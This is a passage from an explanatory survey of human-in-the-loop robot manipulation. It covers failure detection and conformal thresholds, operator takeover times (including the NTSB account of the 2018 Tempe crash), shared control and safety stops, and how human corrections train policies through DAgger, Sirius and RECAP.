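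Tang and Zhi tested the handovers in ten normal runs and ten disturbed runs, in which they moved a box by five centimetres so that the robot would miss its lid. AutoIntervene called the operator in all ten disturbed runs, returned control correctly each time and never interrupted a normal run. They also tested two older methods, adapted to the same robot. LazyDAgger called the operator in four of the disturbed runs and interrupted eight of the normal ones, while RND-DAgger called the operator in eight and interrupted nine. RND-DAgger uses the same threshold for handing control to the operator and back to the robot, and control sometimes returned to the operator immediately after they had given it up.

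These are good results from a small test of one disturbance at one stage of one task. Zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%. The comparison with human gating is broader, covering seven tasks. Operators who switched by hand were in control for an average of 180 seconds per task, compared with 123 seconds with automatic switching, and policies retrained on the automatic handovers did better. Tang and Zhi attribute this to people's tendency to keep control after the robot has recovered.

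### Checking for success instead of failure

*Genie Centurion* checks whether each step is complete, so it does not need to recognise failure. Its Task Sentinel module, a vision-language model of about two billion parameters, does this using the camera image and the instruction. When the step is complete, the robot goes on to the next one. If a time limit expires first, the robot stops and waits for a person.

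The reasoning is that failures take many forms and change as the policy improves, whereas a finished step looks much the same throughout. Training data are also easy to make. People mark where each step begins and ends in the recordings. Frames from the last second of a successful step count as complete, and all other frames count as incomplete.

Waiting for a time limit can delay the handover to a person. A robot that drops the ham two seconds into making a sandwich may go on grasping at nothing until the limit expires. The Sentinel also doesn't account for damage done while completing a step, so the plate that Levine's robot dropped and put away unwashed might well pass. If the Sentinel wrongly marks a step complete, the robot starts the next one with the mistake uncorrected.

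The developers rely on human gating at first, while the policy fails often, and bring in the Sentinel as the policy improves. In a test with one operator and two robots, the robots were waiting for help in about 7% of the recorded frames when the policy succeeded 40% of the time, and in about 4% when it succeeded 80% of the time. These figures don't measure how often the Sentinel judged a step correctly.

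### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

A score is useful only with a threshold. ThriftyDAgger derives its threshold from the supervisor's budget. HG-DAgger records how much a set of networks disagreed each time a person stepped in, and uses the average of the last quarter of those values as its threshold. *SAFE* and Xu et al. use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold with a known limit on false alarms.

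In its simplest form, the developer lets the policy finish the task *n* times without help and notes the highest score in each run. The developer then chooses α, the share of successful runs in which a false alarm would be tolerable, and sorts the *n* highest scores from smallest to largest. The threshold δ is the score in position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, δ is the 95th-lowest score. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds δ is at most α. Scores often rise during the difficult parts of a task, so both detectors use a threshold that changes over time. They average the scores at each moment of the task and rank the runs by their largest excess over that average.

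The guarantee is that no more than 5% of successful runs will set off an alarm at any point. It doesn't cover failed runs, so a detector that produced random scores would satisfy it while missing about 95% of failures. It also doesn't mean that an alarm is 95% likely to be right.

Setting the threshold also requires enough successful runs. The minimum for α = 5% is 19, and the threshold is then the highest score among them. Xu and colleagues had between 12 and 23 successful runs for setting the width of the band on their real-robot tasks, and 12 runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in 13, or about 8%. They also found that changing α made little difference on the real robots, because with so few runs several values of α select the same score as the threshold.

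The most fragile assumption is that conditions stay the same. Xu and colleagues set the detectors' thresholds using runs that started with a flat towel, then tested them on runs that started with a crumpled towel and a spatula beside it. In the other task, they replaced the white and grey towels with a green one. With the old thresholds, most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successes. The successful runs were often slow and jerky, so Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Thresholds based on successes from the new conditions worked better, but a developer would have to collect successful runs at every new site. In *SAFE*, false alarms on new tasks exceeded the chosen rate on three of the five robot and simulation benchmarks.

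A new version of the policy breaks the guarantee in the same way. Retraining changes the internal features that a detector like SAFE uses, and a faster policy reaches each stage of the task earlier, so time-based thresholds no longer match its progress. The detector therefore needs recalibrating after every update, even one that improves the robot. Tang and Zhi do this after every round of training, when they rebuild the memory and recompute the thresholds. But they set those thresholds from single checks on human demonstrations, so there is no conformal guarantee on how often a run by the policy will trigger a false alarm.

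### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 2% of the moments in a robot's working day come just before a failure. A detector raises an alarm at 90% of those moments and, wrongly, at 5% of all the others. In 10,000 moments:

- 200 precede a failure, and the detector flags 180 of them;
- 9,800 do not, and the detector flags 490 of them.

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, about 27%, are real. The detector is good, with a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, but most of its alarms are false because ordinary moments outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1.

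The share of alarms that are real falls as the policy improves. If only 0.2% of moments precede a failure, about 3.5% of the same detector's alarms are real. An operator who answers 28 false alarms for each real one may start to ignore them all, so a detector that worked well early in a deployment can become useless later without changing.

It also matters whether a false-alarm rate applies to each moment or to a whole run. If a task has 50 moments and errors are independent, a 5% rate per moment produces at least one false alarm in 92% of successful runs. Conformal thresholds like those *SAFE* uses limit the rate per run, which is much stricter.

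Requiring two alarms in a row, as AutoIntervene does, can greatly reduce false alarms. If the errors at successive moments were independent, the detector in the example would catch 81% of failures instead of 90%, but 87% of its alarms would be real. In practice, the gain is smaller because whatever misleads a detector at one moment, such as a reflection on a plastic bag, is usually still there at the next.

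### What a missed failure costs

A low share of real alarms isn't necessarily a fault. Smoke detectors go off mostly for toast, and people keep them because a missed fire is so much worse than a needless alarm. The same reasoning gives a rule for robots. Let *p* be the chance that the policy is about to fail, given the current score. Let *c* be the cost of a needless call and *m* the cost of a missed failure. Calling is worthwhile when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means when

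*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*).

If missing a failure is four times as bad as calling a person needlessly, the robot should call once the chance of failure passes 20%. The threshold drops to 1% if missing a failure is 99 times as bad.

The middle row of the table applies this to the detector in the example. The other rows use invented but plausible results for the same detector with a higher and a lower threshold. Losses are for 10,000 moments, in units of one needless call, and each of the 200 dangerous moments counts as a separate failure.

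| Threshold | Failures missed | Needless calls | Cost if *m* = 5 | Cost if *m* = 20 | Cost if *m* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 60%, 1% false alarms) | 80 | 98 | **498** | 1,698 | 16,098 |
| Middle (catches 90%, 5% false alarms) | 20 | 490 | 590 | **890** | 4,490 |
| Low (catches 98%, 20% false alarms) | 4 | 1,960 | 1,980 | 2,040 | **2,760** |

The high threshold is best if a missed failure is less than about 6.5 times as bad as a needless call, and the low threshold is best if it is more than about 92 times as bad. The high threshold probably suits a robot folding shirts, since it can refold a bad one. A lower threshold suits a robot carrying glassware or working near people, even though 91% of its alarms would then be false. Neither the usual choice of α = 5% nor a fixed budget of calls takes into account how bad a missed failure would be, although a fixed budget reflects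 the number of operators available.

The right threshold can also change within a task. When an arm is moving through empty space, the system can wait for clearer evidence before a person takes over, but the handover should come sooner when the arm is lowering a full glass onto a shelf. Hoque and colleagues make a related point about bringing a fork to someone's mouth, where the situation is familiar but small errors matter.

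Strictly, *m* should include only the loss that a call would prevent. If the glass has already left the gripper, a call prevents very little. *Body and Soul* cites one set of experiments in which alarms came too late or prompted needless interventions. In another set it cites, researchers predicted failures early, but none of the four responses they tried reliably raised the success rate. A skilled teleoperator might have succeeded where those responses failed, but a developer should measure how often a call leads to a rescue before lowering the threshold to get more calls.

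## Can a person take over in time?

An alarm is useful only if the person who answers it can act before the damage is done. Suppose a packing robot has gripped a glass jar too near the lid, and the jar starts to slip on the way to a box. A failure detector alerts an operator in another city, who has until the jar falls to intervene. Driving researchers call this interval the time budget, and every step of the handover up to the first useful movement has to fit inside it.

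### One handover, step by step

The operator has to notice the alarm, which may take a second or two if they are busy with another robot. A human-gated system has no alarm, so the operator has to spot a few millimetres of slip on video.

Next, the operator has to understand the scene: what the robot is holding, what it was about to do and what has gone wrong. A camera picture makes this harder because it gives little sense of depth. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), volunteers operated a robot arm with a gamepad while watching it through a webcam. With full manual control, they succeeded in only 34.5% of attempts. In another test by the same group, one operator who could see the arm directly succeeded in all 60 attempts. The tasks and people were different, so the camera can't account for the whole gap, but a remote operator who takes over promptly may still fail at the task.

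The network delays both the picture sent to the operator and the command sent back. Zhou and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds from controller to robot in their laboratory. At 0.2 metres per second, the speed limit in some of their tests, an arm moves 3 millimetres in that time. With a round trip of 250 milliseconds, it moves 5 centimetres. An operator who sees no response may push the stick further and overshoot. Long delays are an old problem in space robotics. Hagenow and colleagues trace the idea of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and the machine works out the movements, partly to settings where delay made direct control impractical.

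The operator's controls may also not match the robot's posture. A joystick that commands speed avoids this problem, because a centred stick means no movement. A glove that copies the operator's hand doesn't. If the robot's hand is closed around a drill and the operator's hand is relaxed and open, the robot's hand springs open at the moment of takeover and drops the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this a gesture jump. Their remedy is to copy changes in the operator's hand instead of its pose. If *t*₀ is the moment of takeover and *v* is the position of a fingertip relative to the wrist, the software looks for a robot hand posture in which

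*v*_robot(*t*) − *v*_robot(*t*₀) ≈ *v*_human(*t*) − *v*_human(*t*₀).

The robot's hand stays still as long as the operator's does. The researchers tested this on a two-armed robot whose hands each have 21 degrees of freedom. Compared with switching directly to ordinary glove control, the method reduced the jump at takeover by 99.8% and failed grasps afterwards by 87.5%. Only two operators took part in the jump test. The method presumably has a drawback, since the operator's hand may no longer match the robot's pose and they have to judge the grip by eye.

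Even with the controls aligned, the policy still has movements queued. In the webcam test, the policy planned eight steps at a time and the robot carried out 15 steps a second, so a full action chunk lasted about half a second. If the software finishes the chunk before responding to the operator, it can delay the takeover by that long. Zhou and colleagues' software checks for human input at every step, so the operator can interrupt a chunk partway through. Cutting a chunk short too abruptly can jolt the robot and shake loose whatever it is holding.

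Suppose our operator takes 1 second to notice the alarm and 1.5 seconds to understand it, the network adds 0.25 seconds, and the unfinished chunk adds 0.5. The first corrective movement then comes 3.25 seconds after the alarm. If the jar takes two seconds to slip out, it will have fallen by then. Stopping the arm automatically at the alarm would give the operator more time in many failures, but here the jar would keep slipping from the stationary gripper.

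If the operator saves the jar, they still have to hand back control at a moment when the policy can continue. In a test of *Assistron*, a robot had opened a drawer and then received the instruction to put a grape in it. The policy kept targeting the drawer until the user steered the arm away, and only then went for the grape. A handback can also happen by accident. Zhou and colleagues' software returns the arm to the policy as soon as the user lets go of the stick, which could be disastrous if the policy then opened the gripper. On the real robot, the software therefore prevents the policy from reversing the user's last gripper command for five seconds.

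### How long drivers take

The best measurements of takeover time come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from an alert or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

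Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device beforehand | +1.33 s |
| Doing a hands-free visual task beforehand | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
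| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert come from five or fewer studies each. Takeover time depends on how much time drivers are given, so it isn't a fixed limit on human speed. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. When the situation was urgent, the average was 2.25 seconds.

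These averages are a poor basis for an operations manager's plans. Response times varied more in conditions where the average was slower (the correlation was 0.82), so the slowest people may need far longer than the mean. Takeover time also covers only the period up to the driver's first action, which may be the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review in which less than 7 seconds was considered too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully, and another in which 10 seconds was judged adequate. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, and only five used a real car.

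### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

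| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
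| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and react. That would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force, but with little time to spare, because the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' studies falls within the same range. The software's alert came far too late. Even if it had sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, the operator would have had less than half the average takeover time.

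Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. Such a delay, like AutoIntervene's two checks in a row, gives the person less time to take over. In Tempe, it used up nearly all the time left after the software recognised the danger.

The operator had been streaming a video throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The company had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the recordings.

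Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so the operator had good reason to expect another uneventful lap. Other operators have also been complacent, meaning that they monitored an automated system inadequately. NTSB cites research that found complacency in simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation crashes, as well as its own investigation of a ship's grounding. Complacency is lower when the task is simple, but people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails. An operator is therefore more likely to miss a failure by a packing robot that fails twice a week than by one that needs help every few minutes.

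Asking people to concentrate harder probably won't solve this. When the robot can wait for an answer, well-timed calls are a better option, as Hoque and colleagues' memory-game experiment suggests.

### What this means for a robot arm

A vehicle at the Tempe car's speed of about 44 miles per hour covers 54 metres in 2.72 seconds, while an arm moving at 0.2 metres per second covers 54 centimetres. An arm can also usually stop and wait, so for many of its failures, such as a misfolded shirt or a missed grasp, a slow takeover only loses working time.

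Contact is different because an arm can knock over a row of bottles by moving much less than 54 centimetres. Once the jar leaves the gripper, it falls one metre in 0.45 seconds. That is less than the fastest average takeover time in any of the 520 driving conditions, so no operator will catch it. For failures like this, the call to the operator has to come before the dangerous movement begins.

Alerts that people can hear or feel, practice, and staying off phones should help robot operators take over, as they help drivers, but the takeover times measured in driving probably won't carry over. Drivers take hold of a familiar wheel on a road they are already watching or can quickly look at, whereas a remote operator may not have seen the robot for an hour. Research on takeovers with robot arms is also newer. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) found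 no earlier framework for robot manipulation that explicitly supported a seamless takeover while recording the correction for retraining. The arm experiments described here measured success and effort, not the time between an alarm and a useful correction, so developers who need that figure will have to measure it with their own operators.

### Sharing control instead of switching it

Shared control can make the switch less abrupt, because the policy keeps contributing while the person corrects it. In SAPS, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, software combines the two commands at each step:

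*a* = α · *a*_policy + (1 − α) · *a*_human.

α is the policy's share of control, and it is 1 whenever the person gives no input. The researchers compared three rules for setting α when the person moves the stick.

- **Takeover:** α drops to 0, so the person has full control.
- **Equal blend:** α is 0.5.
- **Agreement:** α depends on the angle θ between the two commands, according to α = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)). If both point the same way, the policy gets 99.8% of the control. If they are at right angles, each gets half, and if they are opposite, the person gets 99.8%.

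Fourteen people tried all three rules in simulation. Thirteen of them also tried all three on a real arm, where they stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup. The last row gives the score on a standard workload questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100.

| | Policy alone | Person alone | Takeover | Equal blend | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
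| Success on the real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Time under human control, real arm | 0% | 100% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Workload, real arm | – | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

On the real arm, all three rules beat both the policy alone and the person alone, with the person active less than half the time. The gain didn't depend on mixing commands. Takeover, which is a quick switch, had the highest success rate on the real arm and the lowest workload. In simulation, equal blending was no better than manual control, probably because one task required a long movement opposite to the policy's commands, and averaging two equal and opposite commands leaves the arm still.

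The main benefit seems to come from letting the policy do the parts it can do and making it quick and easy to switch to a person for the rest. The policy almost always failed at these tasks on its own, so we can't infer from the study how much shared control would add to a policy that already succeeds 95% of the time.

*Assistron* gives the user time to take over by alerting them before contact. A small network trained to recognise the two seconds before the gripper opens or closes monitors images from the wrist camera. When the network predicts contact and the policy also plans to move the gripper, the software suspends that movement and vibrates the joystick to call the user. The arm therefore doesn't let go of a pen while the user is still locating the cup. The network classified 81.2% of test images correctly, and users could also step in at any time.

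Seventeen novices used the system to rearrange a table in five subtasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. They completed 91.3% of the subtasks on average, compared with 96.3% using only a joystick and 13.7% using only spoken instructions to the policy. The system took slightly longer, 325 seconds against 306, but users were speaking or steering for only 56.5% of that time. They reported less mental and physical effort but trusted the system less than the joystick, which seems reasonable given that it sometimes misunderstood them.

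A person can also steer a policy without moving the robot directly. With the system that Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *RoboPrompt*, the user draws a line on the camera picture, marks a point or gives a rough direction. A small model turns this into a draft action chunk, which the main policy then refines. The policies in question normally start from random noise and remove it in steps until a movement remains. Here the policy starts from a mixture of the draft and noise:

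*z* = (1 − γ) · draft + γ · noise.

At γ = 0 the robot carries out the draft unchanged, and at γ = 1 the policy acts without using the draft. The software raises γ with each new chunk, so control returns to the policy gradually. With ordinary random noise, this return was uneven because even a few refinement steps could change the draft a lot. The researchers therefore work backwards from the draft to find noise from which the policy would produce something similar, then mix in some random noise. This made the return much smoother.

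In a test where the robot had to put bread into a pot or one of two toaster slots, steering raised the π0.5 policy's average task progress from 59.6% to between 72% and 90%, depending on the target. Users steered between two and three times per attempt. The robot moved in the requested direction after more than 99% of these interventions, so ignored instructions can't explain most of the remaining failures. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users did about as well as experienced users, but they intervened more often than the experienced users, who could see failures coming.

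Drawing a line is easier than controlling an arm in three dimensions, but it is probably too slow when a jar is slipping. Pressing a key is faster. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) uses a model that writes each action chunk as a series of symbols, with the broad shape of the movement first and the details later. When the user presses a direction key, the software replaces the first few symbols and the model completes the rest. In a study with seven users, this raised the success rate from 10.0% to 72.5% for putting a banana in a drawer and closing it, and from 16.7% to 93.8% for swapping objects. In a separate test, replacing one symbol sent the arm to the intended block in only 38% of trials and replacing two did so every time, but replacing six made the arm take a less direct path.

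These studies are all small, as is usual in this field. Among 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024, Hagenow and colleagues found 41 with fewer than two participants. Among those with more than two, the median was ten. The large improvements over a failing policy are convincing, but studies with ten volunteers and two or three tasks are too small to show which way of sharing control is best.

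### Protections that don't wait for a person

If harm can happen faster than a person can respond, the protection has to be automatic. The simplest protection is a speed limit. An arm that moves at speed *v*, starts braking after a delay *t* and slows down at rate *b* travels

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*b*)

before it stops. Suppose a sensor triggers the brakes after 0.1 seconds and the arm slows at 2 metres per second squared. It stops within 3 centimetres from a speed of 0.2 metres per second, and within 35 centimetres from 1 metre per second. If a person has to press the button and takes 2.72 seconds, those distances grow to about 55 centimetres and 3 metres.

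Force limits take effect when the robot touches something. The controller caps how hard the motors can push, or stops the arm when it meets more resistance than expected. This protects a bystander fairly well from blunt injuries such as broken ribs, but not from cuts if the robot is holding a knife. The limit may also prevent the robot from doing tasks that need more force, such as opening a stiff drawer.

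A protective stop halts the robot when a sensor detects a dangerous condition, such as a person stepping into its working area. It should not depend on the policy's own interpretation of the scene, because a single mistake could then make both fail. Uber's Volvo, for example, came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber had switched them off during automated driving because its radars and Volvo's might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that the standard system might have prevented the Tempe crash or made it less severe. Uber later changed the frequency of its own radars and left Volvo's system on.

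Every stop must also leave the robot in a safe state, and standing still isn't always safe. An arm that freezes while pouring water keeps pouring, and one that freezes with someone's hand trapped against a table keeps pressing. A gripper that loses power should usually stay closed if it is holding a glass, but should open if it is holding a finger. Developers therefore have to choose the default for each tool and task, and some tasks may need a short programmed movement, such as tilting the jug upright, before the robot stops.

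Humanoids that balance on two legs have a more basic problem, because they need power and constant small corrections just to stand. A simple model treats such a robot as a weight on top of a stiff rod, with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor. If its motors stop correcting, a lean of one degree grows to about 21 degrees within a second. An emergency stop that cuts the power to keep the robot from hitting someone will therefore make it fall over, possibly on that person.

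Stopping the robot's motion while keeping its balance control running is better, though a humanoid in mid-step can't just freeze. It has to put its foot down, and perhaps crouch or sit, before anyone can switch it off. That sequence is itself a skill, and it can fail if a joint is damaged, the floor is slippery or the robot is carrying something heavy. A wheeled base with a low centre of mass avoids most of this difficulty. For a legged robot, the dependable options are an overhead tether or clear floor around it that extends at least as far as it can reach when it falls.

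## How do human corrections improve the model?

When an operator takes over to rescue a robot, the recording can help train the next version of the policy. It is useful because it starts in a situation caused by the policy's mistakes. Demonstrations include few such situations, since a skilled teleoperator rarely misses a grasp or knocks over a cup.

### Why small mistakes grow

A policy that copies demonstrations will sometimes put the gripper slightly in the wrong place. The cameras then show a scene a little unlike anything in the training data, which makes a bigger mistake more likely, and the errors can build up until the task fails. According to Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), this is why imitation easily produces a robot that succeeds half the time but rarely one that succeeds every time. The problem is smaller for a language model that answers a single question, because its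 answer doesn't change its next input.

A short calculation shows how fast the damage can grow. Suppose a task has *T* steps and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is still in a familiar situation. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake and spoils every step from then on. A mistake at the first step spoils *T* steps, one at the second step spoils *T* − 1, and so on, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

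ε · (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε · *T*(*T* + 1) / 2.

This limit grows with the square of the task's length. If ε is 1%, the robot spoils on average about 11 steps of a 50-step task and about 37 of a 100-step task.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell designed DAgger in 2011 to prevent this by recording what the expert would do in the situations the policy reached and adding it to the training data after every round. They proved that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies loses no more than about *u* · *T* · ε compared with the expert, where *T* is the number of steps in the task, ε is the error rate in the situations the policies themselves reach, and *u* is the largest loss one mistake can cause if the expert acts from then on. If a mistake takes two steps to undo and the error rate is 1%, the robot loses at most about one step in a 50-step task and two in a 100-step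 task.

The proof assumes an expert who supplies the right action everywhere the policy goes, and a model flexible enough to fit all those actions at once. For the loss to grow only in proportion to the task's length, the expert must also be able to undo mistakes with little added loss. If a single slip breaks the glass and ends the task, *u* is as large as *T*, and the loss again grows with the square of *T*. Levine's point that robots can fix most of their mistakes with objects is therefore also a reason to expect corrections to work.

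Deployed robots only partly meet these conditions. An operator who takes over shows the right actions from then on, but not what the robot should have done in the seconds before, when the policy was going wrong. Operators also make mistakes. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to collect corrections, but it doesn't predict how much they will improve a particular robot.

### Sirius, an early deployment loop

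Sirius, a system Liu and colleagues built in 2023, applies this idea to a deployed robot. Training starts from a small set of demonstrations. The robot then does the task under an operator who can take over, while a computer trains the next policy on everything recorded up to the previous round. When the round ends, the robot switches to the new policy and the cycle repeats.

Copying all the recordings equally would teach the robot its own errors. Sirius therefore sorts every recorded step into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, the robot's ordinary work, and the 15 robot actions just before each takeover. Those 15 actions last about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time, so they probably include the mistake. If *P*(*c*) is a class's share of the recorded steps and *P*\*(*c*) is the share it should have in training, each step in the class gets the weight

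*w* = *P*\*(*c*) / *P*(*c*).

Corrections get half of the total weight and the actions before a takeover get none. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and ordinary robot work gets whatever is left. With an invented but plausible set of recordings, the weights come out like this:

| Class | Share of recordings | Share in training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 30% | 30% | 1 |
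| Ordinary robot work | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Just before a takeover | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| Corrections | 6% | 50% | 8.3 |

One step of correction then counts as much as 25 steps of ordinary robot work.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod into a drawer. They report that after three rounds, the policy's success rate without human help was 8% higher than that of earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on the real arm. The closest competitor also gave corrections half the total weight, but it weighted all other data equally. In simulation, the policy got worse if corrections received more or less than half the weight, or if the actions before a human takeover were weighted like ordinary ones. The share of time under human control also fell from round to round.

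The recordings with human corrections were the most useful to keep for training. In one simulated task, the researchers limited storage to 500 of more than 3,000 attempts, discarding those with the fewest interventions first. The policy trained on the remaining attempts did at least as well as one trained on all the data, and training took half as long. These results are encouraging, but each task had only one operator, and each real-arm result comes from one training run and 32 trials.

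A reinforcement-learning method, which tries to infer good actions from their results, did badly on the same recordings. Liu and colleagues point out that the operator had rescued every attempt, so all of them ended in success. This left the method without the failures it needs for comparison.

### How RECAP learns from good and bad attempts

RECAP restores that comparison by also letting the robot attempt the task without help. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues introduced the method in *π∗0.6* (2025) and used it to train the Physical Intelligence model of that name. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, then from demonstrations of the target task. Each round of RECAP then works as follows.

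1. The robot attempts the task many times, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who can take over. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. Software turns the label into a score. Every time step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt costs a large extra penalty at the end.
3. A separate model, the value function, learns to predict the remaining score from the camera images and the instruction. In an attempt that will succeed, this is simply minus the number of steps left.
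4. For each moment in the recordings, software calculates the advantage, which measures whether the next 50 steps (about a second) went better or worse than predicted.
5. Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The threshold is usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive.
6. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. At work, it always receives the positive label.

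Written out, the advantage at time *t* is

*A* = (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊₄₉) + *V*(*o*ₜ₊₅₀) − *V*(*o*ₜ),

where *r* is the score for one step, *o* is what the robot observes and *V* is the value function's prediction. Suppose *V* predicts that a folded shirt is 600 steps away, and 50 steps later it predicts 500. The robot has spent 50 steps and come 100 closer, so the advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = +50. If it drops a sleeve and the prediction becomes 620, the advantage is −70.

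The value function helps identify which action caused a failure. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that can't insert the handled filter of an espresso machine because it picked the filter up at the wrong angle. If recordings with that grasp tend to end badly, the predicted score falls as soon as the robot makes the grasp, before it tries to insert the filter.

There is also a mathematical reason why a label in the input can produce a better policy. Let π_ref be the mixture of human and robot behaviour in the recordings, and let *I* mean that an action beats the threshold. One way to improve on the mixture is to make each action more likely in proportion to its chance of beating the threshold:

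π_new(*a* | *o*) ∝ π_ref(*a* | *o*) · *p*(*I* | *a*, *o*).

By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side is proportional to π_ref(*a* | *I*, *o*), which is how the mixture behaves when its actions are good. The model has learned this behaviour from the labelled recordings, so developers can get the improved policy by asking the model for positive actions, without running the value function on the working robot.

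Every action in a human correction gets a positive label, whatever its advantage, while the labels for the robot's own actions in the same attempt still depend on the value function. The conference version of *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) compares this to DAgger, which treats whatever the expert does as right. The rule probably also protects useful recoveries. If only the best 40% of actions count as positive, a slow, careful recovery might otherwise get a negative label, and the policy would learn to avoid it. But the policy also learns the operator's hesitations as good behaviour.

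Each round starts from the pretrained model instead of the latest version, because repeated fine-tuning can make a policy drift. A round takes an average of about 200 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip, and the most demanding took 520. This is cheap for AI training, so robot time and human labour probably cost more.

### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot. The table compares the results with those of the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. An attempt that exceeds the time limit counts as a failure.

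| Task | Time limit | Attempts collected | Change after RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 unaided in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
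| Folding, labelling and stacking a box | 600 s | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled in the second round |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes for a chocolate factory.

These are large gains from a few hundred attempts, but they weren't steady. On the boxes, throughput fell after the first round before doubling in the second, so a developer who judged the method by one update might have given up on it. The robot was also tested where it had collected its data. The results show that a robot can get much better at a job in one place, which is what a customer wants, but not that it would do better at the next site.

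The label seems to matter as well as the data. Amin and colleagues trained two alternatives to RECAP on the same T-shirt recordings. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates high-advantage actions more strongly and largely ignores the rest, reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, also did far worse than RECAP.

### When the correction itself is clumsy

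Amin and colleagues did not expect corrections to be enough, even with expert operators. Taking over disrupts the task, the quality of corrections varies, and it is hard to use them to teach the robot subtle things such as overall speed. Once the robot folded T-shirts nearly as fast as the expert, the researchers found it hard to correct it at all. In their view, corrections are for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself.

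The difficulty is greater on humanoids. *ROVE* (2026), by researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes takeovers of a humanoid with dexterous hands. A supervisor pauses the policy, and an operator wearing a VR headset copies the robot's pose as closely as possible before taking control. In what the researchers call the adaptation stage, even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hand back or need time to get used to the robot's posture. When the researchers trained a policy to imitate everything the operators did, as HG-DAgger does, it often hesitated too, and it performed worse on both test tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

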